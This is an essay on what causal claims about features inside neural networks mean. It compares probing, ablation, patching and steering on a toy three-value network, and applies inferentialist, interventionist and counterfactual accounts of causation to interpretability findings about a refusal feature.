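# What causal claims about features inside neural networks mean, and which inferences they license

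## Features, interventions and the claim that a feature causes an output

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers in the field now mainly study large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They look for *features*, patterns in a network's internal numbers that each seem to correspond to a recognisable concept, and they often report that a feature causes the model to behave in a certain way. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern inside its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they pushed the model's internal numbers towards that pattern. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), Claude would then talk only about the bridge, and even identified itself as the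 bridge.

Anyone who says that the feature caused the output about bridges has picked one pattern out of a great many, changed it in one particular way, and drawn a conclusion that may go well beyond the experiment.

### From a prompt to a probability

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out how one works. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. If h_{ℓ−1} stands for the lists after layer ℓ−1, then layer ℓ computes

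h′ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}), and then h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention module, Attn, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the available positions and adds a weighted sum of information from them. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Layers only add to the running list, which researchers call the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have contributed so far.

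After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score, or logit, for each possible next token, then rescales the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3.5 makes one token about 33 times as probable as the other. Researchers often report the effects of their experiments as changes in this difference.

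*Activations* are the numbers a network computes at an internal point while it processes an input. In GPT-2 Small, an older, small model that researchers still study, the residual stream has 768 activations at each position, and the middle of each MLP has 3,072. Activations change with the prompt, while the weight matrices stay fixed after training.

### What researchers count as a feature

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single number in one of these lists. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond strongly to several unrelated things, so "What does neuron 412 stand for?" is a poor question. A popular explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its lists have places, so features must share neurons. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis because neurons with mixed responses can also arise when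 there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Concepts that do not correspond to single neurons may correspond to combinations of them. A *direction* φ assigns a fixed weight to each number in the list of activations h, and its strength on a given input is the weighted sum φᵀh. Some features may need several directions, which together span a *subspace*.

Finding good directions by hand is hopeless at scale, so researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

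h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ.

The directions φ are the same for every input, while the strengths α vary and are mostly zero. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder's middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, unlike the narrow middle layer of an ordinary autoencoder. The training goal is to reconstruct the activations accurately from as few features as possible, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states as a sparse coding problem. This goal does not involve the model's output. The standard version also gives each feature exactly one direction, and Dalili (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows that this can break a multidimensional feature into many fragments.

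Researchers disagree about what the word "feature" should imply. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This makes every feature causally relevant by definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature only as a subspace and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Their definition is the better starting point because it leaves a feature's meaning and causal relevance to be tested.

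### The network as a causal model

A *causal model* is a set of variables with one equation each, which together determine what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. A neural network fits this description unusually well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. Intervening on H₁ means replacing its equation with a chosen value and running the remaining equations as before. The network contains no hidden randomness, so the same input and the same intervention always give the same result. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, say that a model's computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from its inputs to its output probabilities.

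A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes it as something of a paradox that the causal relations among a network's parts are known exactly, yet explaining its predictions remains one of the hard problems of AI. Researchers can use the exact causal graph to work out what happens to the output if someone sets neuron 412 to zero, but the graph has no variable called "refusal" or "Golden Gate Bridge". A researcher who wants to talk about those has to define new variables in terms of the old ones. There is usually more than one way to do this, and a researcher can be certain about the network's arithmetic while still being unsure about the definitions.

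Four methods supply most of the evidence about features.

In *probing*, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the activations at one point in the network. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it gives only a correlation because probing changes nothing in the network.

In *ablation*, a researcher replaces a component's contribution with zero, its average or a value from another input, then runs the rest of the computation. The resulting change in the output shows how much the output depended on the component, relative to that replacement.

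*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of copying one component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. The researcher picks the multiple, and a large one can produce activations that no ordinary prompt would.

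### A network with three internal values

Makelov and colleagues also built a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x is either 1 or −1. The network computes three hidden values, h = (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and then the output y = 2·h2 + h3. Since h2 is always 0 and h3 equals x, the output equals the input. The table shows the result of applying each method to one hidden value at a time.

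| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value when x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Does a probe on it predict y? | always | no better than chance | always |
| y at x = 1, after setting it to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y at x = 1, after patching in its value from x = −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| y at x = 1, after adding 1 to it | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Anyone who knows h1 can predict y perfectly. But h1 does not appear in the equation for y, so setting h1 to 50 does not change y.

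The situation is reversed for h2, which is 0 on both inputs, so a probe cannot use it to tell them apart. Every version of ablation, like patching from the other input, replaces 0 with 0 and so leaves the output unchanged. But setting h2 to −1 when x is 1 changes the output to 2·(−1) + 1 = −1, which is the output for the other input. A given change in h2 changes y by twice as much as the same change in h3.

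Only h3 both varies with the input and affects the output. Copying its value from the run on −1 into the run on 1 changes y from 1 to −1.

Makelov and colleagues call h1 *causally disconnected* because no setting of it changes the output. They call h2 *dormant* because swapping in values it takes on other inputs barely changes the output, but some other value would change it a great deal. Dormancy is therefore relative to a *population of inputs*, the set of prompts or data over which a claim is meant to hold. If x could take a third value at which h2 was no longer 0, h2 would stop being dormant even though the equation for y stayed the same.

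Directions like h1 are common in real networks. The second matrix in a GPT-2 Small MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions, three quarters of the total, can vary without affecting what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Some of them may well track a concept closely.

Makelov and colleagues and Wu, Geiger and colleagues accept the arithmetic in the table but disagree about what the example shows. Makelov and colleagues use it to argue that patching a blend of h1 and h2 can imitate the effect of patching h3, which they call an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label and think such cases simply reflect how networks spread information over many neurons.

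Most people would first say that h3 causes y. But if a cause of y is anything whose change would change y, then h2 also qualifies, and it has a larger effect than h3. A stricter definition might also require a cause to vary over the inputs that actually occur, but few would deny that a smoke detector's wiring has a causal role in the alarm, even though it is idle on every day without a fire. h1 seems the easiest to rule out, yet evidence from a probe would support it exactly as well as h3. The equations describe this network completely, so any remaining disagreement must be about what "causes" means.

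### Four things the claim can mean

Research papers often avoid the word "cause". They write that a feature "encodes", "mediates", "controls" or "is responsible for" something, and these verbs mean different things. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half used wording that can suggest more than the method could establish. The estimate is rough. Language models did most of the rating, a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's score, and the share ranges from 47 to 54 per cent depending on the treatment of conventional phrases. In the most common mismatch, an experiment shows that changing some component changes the output, but the paper then describes what the component does, or calls it *the* circuit for the behaviour.

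The statement that a feature causes an output can express at least four different claims. Each claim needs different evidence (its *inferential base*) and supports different conclusions (its *inferential target*).

The claim that a feature causes an output can mean that the feature affects outputs in general. This is a claim about an average, so it is incomplete unless it specifies what the average is over. Asiaee proposes stating both the distribution of inputs and the distribution of interventions, since changing either changes the claim. In the three-value network, for example, the average effect of h2 is zero over patches between the two inputs, but 2 over interventions that set h2 to 1.

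A speaker may instead mean that the feature caused *this* output. Suppose a model complied with a harmful request that it should have refused, and an engineer wants to know whether a different value of some feature would have led to a refusal on that prompt. The engineer can't learn this from an average over a thousand other prompts, because a feature that matters on most prompts may have had no effect on this one. Joshi and colleagues place such questions on the highest rung of a ladder of causal questions, which runs from correlations through the effects of interventions to what would have happened in a particular case. Because the network is deterministic, the engineer can run the same prompt again with the feature changed, but still has to choose what value to change it to.

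Saying that a feature is part of the *mechanism* is a stronger claim than saying it has an effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe a causal mechanism as a function that turns some variables into others, and note that some researchers use the word only for a complete pathway from input to output. Meeting either standard requires showing what the feature contributes and what happens to that contribution afterwards. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several steps between a successful probe and a mechanism: whether the network uses the information, whether changing a component matters, what job the component does, and how the jobs fit together. An ablation provides evidence about the second step, but even there the result can be ambiguous, because later components sometimes make up for the loss of an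 earlier one. A small drop in the output may then mean that the component did little, or that something else took over its work.

Finally, a developer may care only about control, meaning whether turning a feature up will make the model do more of what they want. Mueller and colleagues treat locating and editing a behaviour as a separate goal from explaining it, one that does not require understanding the parts involved. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism that has passed causal tests may still not offer a reliable way to control the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. Control is also possible through a part that does not normally contribute to the output. In the three-value network, anyone who can set h2 can give y any value, although h2 contributes nothing to y on either of the inputs the network receives.

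## What the claim means on an inferentialist account

People who accept every equation of the three-value network can still disagree about whether h2 causes the output. Philosophers have usually tried to settle such disagreements with a definition of the form "X causes Y if and only if the world meets some condition." Inferentialists instead ask what someone needs to know before asserting that X causes Y, and what that person may then conclude. On their view, the answers give the meaning of the claim.

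### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Inferentialism holds that a sentence has its meaning because of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. Wilfrid Sellars set out the view in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom has developed it since the 1990s. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, describes it as an inversion of more familiar theories, on which the meaning of a sentence is the condition under which it is true, and a valid inference is one that preserves truth. Inferentialists start from inference and treat talk of truth and reference as a way of stating openly how people already reason.

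Most of this reasoning consists of *material inferences*, which are good because of what their words mean rather than their logical form. Anyone who understands the words can infer "the streets will be wet" from "it is raining". "It is raining, so the streets will be dry" has the same logical form but is a bad inference.

A further premise can spoil a good material inference. "It is raining, so the street is wet" is a good inference, but it fails if the street has a roof. This happens often in causal reasoning. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a researcher removes a feature, it is reasonable to conclude that the model uses that feature to refuse, until the researcher notices that the model now answers every request with gibberish.

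Brandom divides a sentence's role into the circumstances in which a speaker may properly apply it and the consequences of applying it. When a driver is said to be "over the limit", the circumstances are a breath test above some threshold, and the consequences include a ban on driving home. Someone who knew the threshold but not that anything followed from exceeding it would understand only half of the phrase. Casini (2012), in *Causality in Complex Systems*, complains that older theories of meaning were similarly one-sided, because verificationists looked only at when people may apply an expression and the classical pragmatists only at what follows from applying it.

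### Reiss's account of causal claims

Julian Reiss, a philosopher of science, has applied the idea to causal claims in the biomedical and social sciences. In *Causation in the sciences* (2012), he connects a causal claim both to its inferential base and to a target of explanations, predictions, interventions and attributions of responsibility. The result of a clinical trial belongs in the base, along with statements about how the investigators designed the trial and ruled out bias.

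Different causal claims can have different targets. *What causes what?*, the University of Konstanz's report of a talk by Reiss, gives the example of Billy, who throws something at an iPad and shatters it. Suzy has thrown too, and her throw would have broken it anyway. A witness may say that Billy's throw caused the iPad to shatter, and may conclude that the throw explains the damage and that Billy is at fault, but not that the iPad would have survived if Billy had not thrown. For that conclusion, the base must also include the claim that there was no backup cause. The same inference can fail in a neural network when later components make up for one that a researcher has removed.

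Reiss's best-known example concerns aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce on crops. Suppose a controlled trial on mice finds more liver cancer among the animals that ate it. The investigators may then say that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in mice, and use this claim to explain tumours in the exposed mice and to predict what the same dose will do to similar ones. Casini (2012), in *Causation*, quotes a passage in which Reiss says that speakers are entitled to conclusions about a substance's toxicity in a population only if their base includes evidence about that population. The trial on mice therefore does not entitle anyone to say that aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans, whose bodies might process the poison differently, even though both claims can be shortened to "aflatoxin causes liver cancer".

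The purpose of a causal claim also matters. An epidemiologist may want to know whether aflatoxin explains a correlation between exposure and cancer in a region. A government may want to know whether controlling aflatoxin would reduce deaths, and a person who has eaten contaminated maize wants to know their own chance of falling ill. These questions can have different answers. Aflatoxin could cause many cancers in a region where destroying the contaminated maize would save nobody, because people there would starve without it.

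Reiss (2011), in *Third time's a charm*, turns these observations into a test of whether "causes" has the same meaning in two claims, "X causes Y" and "Z causes W". It does to the extent that the first claim is inferentially connected to the same kinds of propositions about X and Y as the second is to propositions about Z and W. Sameness of meaning is therefore a matter of degree.

### Inference licences

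Nancy Cartwright reached a similar position by a different route. In *Causation*, she examines the leading theories of causal laws and finds that each works fairly well for the systems its supporters favour but fails on those favoured by supporters of rival theories. She concludes that causal laws have no interesting feature in common. On her account, the context fixes a loose set of inferences that a speaker who uses the word "cause" is entitled to make, and the speaker has used the word correctly if those conclusions are sound.

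The verb "causes" licenses fewer inferences than a more specific verb would. Cartwright uses the example of a carburettor, which mixes petrol with air. Equations can describe how much petrol reaches the engine. But a mechanic who also knows that low-pressure air *sucks* petrol out of a nozzle can see why widening the air passage may be counterproductive, since it changes the pressure drop that draws the petrol out. Similarly, a researcher who says that one part of a network copies a name from an earlier position, or suppresses a repeated word, tells readers more than one who says only that it causes the output.

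*Loose Talk Kills* (Cartwright, 2016) argues that where a science lacks a well-established theory of a concept, the method researchers use to test a claim does much to determine what the claim means. Researchers may then establish a claim by one method but draw conclusions that follow only from a similar-sounding claim, which would have needed a different test. Cartwright calls this "inference by pun".

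Her main case is development policy. A randomised trial can show that a programme worked somewhere. Officials then say that the programme "works", which suggests that it works widely, and they adopt it because they expect it to work in their own area. The trial supports that expectation only if the same causal law holds in both places. To expect the same positive average effect, they would normally also need to know that the factors that help or hinder the programme are similarly distributed in both. The trial provides no evidence for either assumption.

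Policy reports also make causal claims that are hard to connect to anything definite in the world. In its 1994 Jobs Study, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded that the principal cause of high unemployment was its members' inability to adapt quickly to change. It is not obvious what "inability to adapt" refers to or how to measure it. Philosophers of economics who favour inferentialism reply that the claim had a clear role in the report's argument. The OECD supported it with estimates of the unemployment that persists even through booms, and with studies of particular institutions such as unemployment benefits. It then rejected rival views that mainly blamed technology, imports from low-wage countries or fierce competition, along with the policies that went with them. It also issued about 70 detailed recommendations, nearly all meant to make economies more adaptable.

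The example describes well how people used the claim, but some of those uses were mistakes. Critics argued that the correlations between countries were too weak and unstable to support it. The OECD itself later accepted that deregulation did not follow, since good regulation can also make a labour market flexible. An inferentialist therefore has to distinguish between the conclusions people draw from a claim and those they are entitled to draw. Even a well-supported claim may license few conclusions that a government can use. *The Evidence for Free Trade and Its Background Assumptions* (Mireles-Flores 2021) argues this about research on the effects of opening up trade.

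### One meaning or many

Reiss thinks that if different methods and purposes go with different inferences, "causes" has many meanings. On his view the word is unspecific, and careful writers should replace it with several better-defined concepts.

The aflatoxin example gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. "It is raining in Oslo" and "it is raining in Cairo" need different evidence and license different conclusions about who needs an umbrella, but "raining" means the same in both. One could equally say that the claims about mice and humans differ only in the population they are about. Reiss's case is stronger when the kind of evidence and the kind of conclusion both change. A trial may show that a drug raises the death rate among patients by one per cent, which justifies withdrawing it. A post-mortem may show that the drug killed a particular patient, which justifies blaming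 the doctor. Neither claim justifies the other action. *Causation in the social sciences* (Reiss 2009) bases its argument for many concepts of causation on this close link between evidence, inference and purpose.

Casini accepts inferentialism but rejects Reiss's conclusion. He argues that "causes" expresses one vague cluster concept, whose criteria overlap from case to case. His first argument is that Reiss applies a double standard. Reiss needs phrases such as "raises the probability of" to explain what "causes" means in a given case, but speakers also use those phrases on different evidence and for different purposes. If every such difference created a new meaning, "raises the probability of" would have countless meanings too. But if similar uses of that phrase can share a meaning, so can similar uses of "causes".

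This is a good argument against giving every causal claim its own meaning, but it does not show that the uses of "causes" form only one cluster. They might form three or ten, each as vague as "raises the probability of".

Casini argues that the several clusters form one because scientists can communicate across fields. There would be separate concepts only if groups of people used the word by different rules and either never managed to agree on them or never noticed the difference. Casini finds both unlikely, because scientists from different fields work together on causal questions. In the EnviroGenoMarkers project, chemists, molecular biologists, epidemiologists and statisticians study how pollution and diet lead to disease, and they agree on which findings would strengthen the case for a causal link. Casini adds that a trial on mice surely has some bearing on whether aflatoxin causes cancer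 in people.

Evidence for one claim does bear on another, but it can do so without the two sharing a concept, as a falling barometer bears on whether to cancel a picnic. Scientists can also collaborate without sharing concepts. Cartwright cites the historian Peter Galison, who found that scientific groups with different concepts often communicate in a simplified "pidgin" that is too limited for either group's own work. In any case, Casini concludes only that "causes" *can* be one concept, and that people should work towards making it one.

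Jon Williamson defends a single meaning more firmly. *Epistemic causality and its application to the social and cognitive sciences* (Shan, Taylor and Williamson, 2023) presents a version of his view in which causality is a tool for predicting, explaining and controlling things, and causal facts are facts about what it is rational to believe. A set of rules for judging causal claims from evidence is optimal if it does best on several criteria, such as leading to successful predictions and rarely producing judgments that later have to be reversed. A causes B if every optimal set of rules would count that claim as established given all the particular facts, past, present and future. If the optimal sets disagree, there is no fact about whether A causes B.

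Shan and colleagues object to pluralism because people rarely ask which sense of "cause" a speaker has in mind, whereas they might well ask whether "probability" means a degree of belief or a frequency. That may be true in medicine, but people can also fail to ask because they are confused. Joshi and colleagues found that interpretability papers often use wording that can suggest too much, and readers who do not ask what it means may be misreading it.

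Shan and colleagues also find it hard to see how anyone could produce a counterexample to the theory, since any optimal set of rules would surely take account of a conclusive reason to believe that A causes B. This protects the theory, but nobody has an optimal set of rules, so a researcher cannot use the definition to judge whether today's evidence about a feature is enough.

For practical guidance they turn to a separate principle, *evidential pluralism*. To establish that A causes B, we have to show both that A and B are correlated and that a mechanism links them. In the three-value network, only h3 meets both conditions, because h1 has no path to the output and h2 never varies on the inputs the network receives. On this principle, a probe alone could not establish that a feature causes refusal, and neither could an experiment that forced the feature to values it never takes.

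Treating "causes" as having many meanings instead of one shifts the burden of proof but does not reduce it. On Williamson's view, saying "causes" commits a speaker to a full set of predictions, explanations and means of control, so the speaker needs a lot of evidence before using the word. On Reiss's view, a speaker may use the word on less evidence but can then conclude less from it. Cartwright points out that on either view, someone has to argue that the method used to establish the claim supports the conclusions drawn from it.

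### What "this feature causes refusal" licenses

Two hypothetical papers study the same language model and the same feature F, a direction in the model's residual stream. Both report that F causes refusal. In the first paper's ablation experiment, the model refuses 190 of 200 harmful requests, but only 30 after the researchers set the strength of F to zero. In the second paper's steering experiment, the model refuses 4 of 200 harmless requests, but 170 after the researchers add a multiple of F's direction. The table gives the base and the target of each claim.

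| | Ablation paper | Steering paper |
|---|---|---|
| Base: prompts | 200 harmful requests | 200 harmless requests |
| Base: intervention | Set F to zero | Add a fixed multiple of F |
| Base: result | Refusals fall from 190 to 30 | Refusals rise from 4 to 170 |
| Base: background | The model still writes sensible text, and zero is a fair stand-in for the absence of F | The model still writes sensible text, and the new replies are real refusals |
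| Target: explanation | F helps to explain why the model refused many of these harmful requests | The added F explains why the model refused these harmless requests |
| Target: prediction | Without F, the model will comply with most requests like these | With the same amount of F added, the model will refuse most requests like these |
| Target: intervention | To make the model refuse less, remove F | To make the model refuse more, add F |
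| Target: responsibility | Whoever removes F shares the blame for harmful answers that follow | Whoever adds F shares the blame for needless refusals that follow |
| Not yet licensed | Adding F makes the model refuse more | The model uses F when it refuses of its own accord |

No entry in the target appears in both columns. A developer who read only the ablation paper and turned F up to make the model safer would be relying on an ambiguity in "F causes refusal". The phrase seems to permit the inference, and the steering paper's evidence would support it for requests like those tested, but the ablation paper contains no evidence about what happens when F increases.

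This difference can change whether a paper reports that h2 in the three-value network causes the output. A paper that relied on ablation would report that it does not, and one that relied on steering would report that it does. Both would describe their experiments correctly, and they would contradict each other only if "causes" had the same content in both.

Someone who thinks causal claims have a single meaning can reply that the papers share a concept and that each paper's claim is incomplete. The full claims would be "setting h2 to zero does not change the output" and "adding 1 to h2 changes the output". This reply is fair, and it requires the papers to name the intervention, as Reiss would.

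The word "refusal" needs the same care, because one paper might count any reply that opens with an apology, while the other might count any reply that leaves out the harmful information. Economists face a similar problem with unemployment. If statistics count people who work off the books as jobless, generous benefits could raise the official rate by drawing people into undeclared work, even if no more people were out of work.

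Responsibility is the hardest part of the target to infer from either base. Suppose the model refuses a request, and still refuses it after researchers set F to zero. Removing F alone can't show whether F contributed to the original refusal, because F may have been in Billy's position, producing the refusal while another component was ready to take over.

### Objections

Inferentialism in general faces the problem of *holism*. If a sentence's meaning depends on its inferences, and those connect it to many other sentences, then a change in one belief seems to change the meaning of everything, and no two people would share any meanings. Two researchers who disagreed about whether F affects tone would mean different things by "F causes refusal", so they could not disagree about that claim. Casini assumes for the sake of argument that someone can solve this problem, and adds that speakers need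 only enough overlap in the inferences they accept to treat their uses as similar. That is plausible for ordinary conversation, though it leaves open how much overlap is enough. Researchers can avoid the worst of the problem by writing down the few inferences that matter to them. Two people who accept the same table of inferences mean the same thing for their purposes, whatever they believe about tone.

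*Entitlement depends on causal facts, so it cannot explain them.* The natural explanation of why a randomised trial entitles anyone to a causal claim is that randomisation keeps other causes of the outcome from influencing who gets the treatment. This explanation already uses the word "causes", so inferentialism seems to get the order of explanation backwards.

Inferentialists have two replies. Casini argues in *Causality in Complex Systems* that the account concerns the conditions for endorsing a causal claim, not the conditions that make it true, so it can explain what people mean without settling what causation is. A bolder reply is that successful inference needs no further foundation. On this view, people keep the rules of reasoning that serve their purposes and change the ones that fail, and would do so whether or not the rules had a deeper basis.

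The modest reply is sound, but the bold one is difficult to accept for neural networks, because a network's equations explain why some inferences succeed. The equations are why changing h1 leaves the output unchanged, and they held before anyone reasoned about them. Shan and colleagues leave room for this point. They do not propose to treat tables and chairs as facts about rational belief, because supposing that tables and chairs exist independently of our beliefs is simpler and works. The same reasoning applies to the effect of one number on another in a network. It applies less clearly to "refusal", which someone has to define before asking what affects it.

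*The account needs a settled practice, which interpretability lacks.* Toxicologists have had a long time to learn when results in mice carry over to people, so an inferentialist can study what they do and report the rules. Researchers who study features still disagree about the rules. For example, Makelov and colleagues and Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute what a successful patching experiment establishes. If meaning comes from the accepted inferences, and people do not agree on which to accept, an inferentialist seems to have nothing to report.

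Casini would reply that meaning is always open to renegotiation, and that an inferentialist can help by making people's commitments explicit. Allen describes one way to do this, in which an expert lists the statements they assert and those they deny, and a language model looks for combinations that seem to clash. The expert then withdraws a statement, refines it or rejects the criticism. Suppose a researcher asserts that F causes refusal and denies that adding F would make the model refuse more. If they see no clash between the two, they are probably using "causes" as the ablation paper does. This method helps find out what someone means, but not whether they ought to mean it, since two researchers could hold consistent positions that license opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

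Cartwright has a better answer than waiting for the practice to settle. Researchers can define exactly what they mean by "causes", prove that a given method detects that relation, and prove which conclusions follow from it. Her example is causal Bayes nets, diagrams that represent causes with arrows and obey a few axioms linking the arrows to probabilities. For systems that satisfy the axioms, mathematicians have proved that certain methods find the arrows, and that the arrows license predictions about certain precisely defined manipulations. A researcher with access to a network's equations is unusually well placed to check whether such conditions hold. But the proofs cover only the relation that the axioms describe, so a developer who wants to know whether turning F up will make a model safer still needs a reason to think that this relation is the one that matters.

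## What interventionist, counterfactual and mechanistic accounts add

The best-developed account of such a relation is interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward has worked out since the 1990s. It ties causation to what would happen if something changed only the supposed cause. Researchers who experiment on features tend to assume something similar. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), changing a causal feature should change the model's behaviour predictably.

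Philosophers have also asked whether one event would have happened without another, and how a system's parts together produce its behavior. These approaches give different answers about the three-value network, where h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2·h2 + h3.

### Causes as handles

The idea that a cause is something we can use to change its effect is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an influential version by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, on which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The requirement should instead be that the change affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, whether or not the agent acts freely. For example, if an experimenter freely gives patients a drug that does nothing, they may still recover because of the placebo effect.

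Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a definition that does not mention agents. X causes Y in circumstances B if and only if X has two different values, x₁ and x₂, and Y has two different values, y₁ and y₂, such that changing X from x₁ to x₂ by some intervention would change Y from y₁ to y₂. An intervention I on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
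2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that influences I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

Overwriting an activation meets condition 1 because the program discards the value it would have computed. The experiment can still violate condition 3 if a researcher adds a feature only to harmful prompts, then compares their refusal rate with that of unmodified harmless prompts. A prompt's harmfulness then determines whether the feature is added and also independently makes refusal more likely. Running every prompt both with and without the added feature avoids this problem. Conditions 2 and 4 are harder to meet when changing one feature also alters others.

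On this definition, h1 does not cause y, because no setting of h1 changes y. But h3 does, because when x is 1, changing h3 from 1 to −1 changes y from 1 to −1. Changing h2 from 0 to −1 has the same effect, so h2 also causes y.

Some interventionists also require that the intervention be possible, meaning that we have a coherent account of what it would involve and what would follow. They can then deny that being a raven causes a bird to be black, since nobody knows what changing a raven into a kitten would involve. This requirement does not exclude h2, because anyone can set h2 to −1 and calculate the result from the equations.

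The definition is also easy to satisfy because it requires only *some* suitable intervention. Woodward considers a stronger version, in which *every* intervention that changes X from x₁ to x₂ must change Y from y₁ to y₂. The two versions can disagree when a value covers several cases. Suppose a researcher describes h3 only as "1" or "not 1", and y only as positive or not positive. When x is 1, setting h3 to −1 makes y negative, so h3 is a cause on the weaker version. But setting h3 to 0.5, which is also "not 1", leaves y positive, so h3 is not a cause on the stronger version. Describing a feature as "on" or "off" raises the same problem, since zero, an average and a negative number could all count as off. Woodward sees no clear sense in which either version is more correct.

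Critics often complain that the theory is circular, because its four conditions mention causes. Henning Strandin, in a seminar abstract from Stockholm University, argues that the theory looks like an analysis of the concept of causation but cannot succeed as one, and suggests restating it to avoid that confusion. This circularity is harmless in an experiment, because a researcher can check the conditions without already knowing whether X affects Y. The researcher does need to know about the other routes from the intervention to Y.

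### Stability, specificity and proportionality

So many things satisfy Woodward's definition that he needs further ways to tell causes apart. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, he uses his book *Causation with a Human Face* to urge philosophers to distinguish among kinds of causal relationship, not only between causal and non-causal ones. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) discusses three characteristics that make some causal claims more useful than others.

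A causal relationship is *stable* to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions changed. In the three-value network, adding 1 to h2 always adds 2 to y, whatever the input. The effects of steering a language model are usually much less stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that they depend heavily on the layer, the steering strength, the prompts and the model's design.

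*Specificity* concerns how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's tuning dial is a more specific cause of what comes out of the speaker than its on-off switch. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes a maximally specific cause as one with several states, each of which produces one, or close to one, distinct state of the effect. When x is 1, y equals 1 + 2·h2, so every value of h2 gives a different value of y. Woodward also calls a cause specific if it has few other effects. A steering vector that produces refusals but also makes the model incoherent is not specific in this sense.

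A causal claim is *proportional* if it describes the cause at the right level of detail. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. "The scarlet colour caused the peck" is true on the weaker version of Woodward's definition, but it leaves out that crimson would have worked too. "The red colour caused the peck" includes this. Woodward proposes that, other things being equal, we should prefer claims that more fully represent what the effect depends on. The feature label "refusal of questions about explosives" is likewise too narrow if the feature has the same effect on all harmful requests.

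h2 is an excellent cause of y by the standards of stability and fine control, even though it contributes nothing to y on either input the network receives.

### What would have happened otherwise

An engineer who wants to know why a model refused a particular prompt needs a test for what caused a single event. The simplest is the *but-for test*, under which event C caused event E if both happened and E would not have happened without C.

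Neural networks are unusually well suited to counterfactual tests, because an engineer can rerun the same prompt with one internal variable changed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines the counterfactual result as the output the network would have produced under an intervention on that variable, with all other external factors held fixed.

The test has two well-known faults. First, it counts too many events as causes. Casini points out that a president who dies from an assassin's bullet would not have died that way if the president's grandmother had never given birth, yet nobody would call that birth the cause of death. Second, the test can miss a cause when there is a backup. In Reiss's example, Billy's throw broke the iPad, but Suzy's would have broken it if his had not, so Billy's throw fails the test. The usual repair, which Joseph Halpern and Judea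 Pearl turned into a general definition, is to hold fixed the fact that Suzy's throw did not break the iPad and then apply the test again.

What we hold fixed matters for h1 too. If someone changes h1 alone to −1 when x is 1, h3 is still 1, and so is y. It is also natural to say that y would have been −1, because on the actual inputs h1 is −1 only when x is, but this reasons backwards from h1 to its cause and then forwards to y. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, avoids this by imagining a "small miracle" that changes an event while leaving the past almost entirely as it was. An intervention similarly changes h1 without changing x.

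The result for h2 is more surprising. When x is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1. Any other value of h2 would have changed y. If h2 had been −1, for example, y would have been −1. "h2 was 0" therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of "y was 1".

This resembles a gardener's failure to water a plant, which interventionists accept as a cause of the plant's death. On some rival theories, a cause must transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect, so an omission cannot be a cause. A similar idea could be applied to the network by measuring what each hidden value adds to the output. When x is 1, h3 adds 1 and h2 adds nothing.

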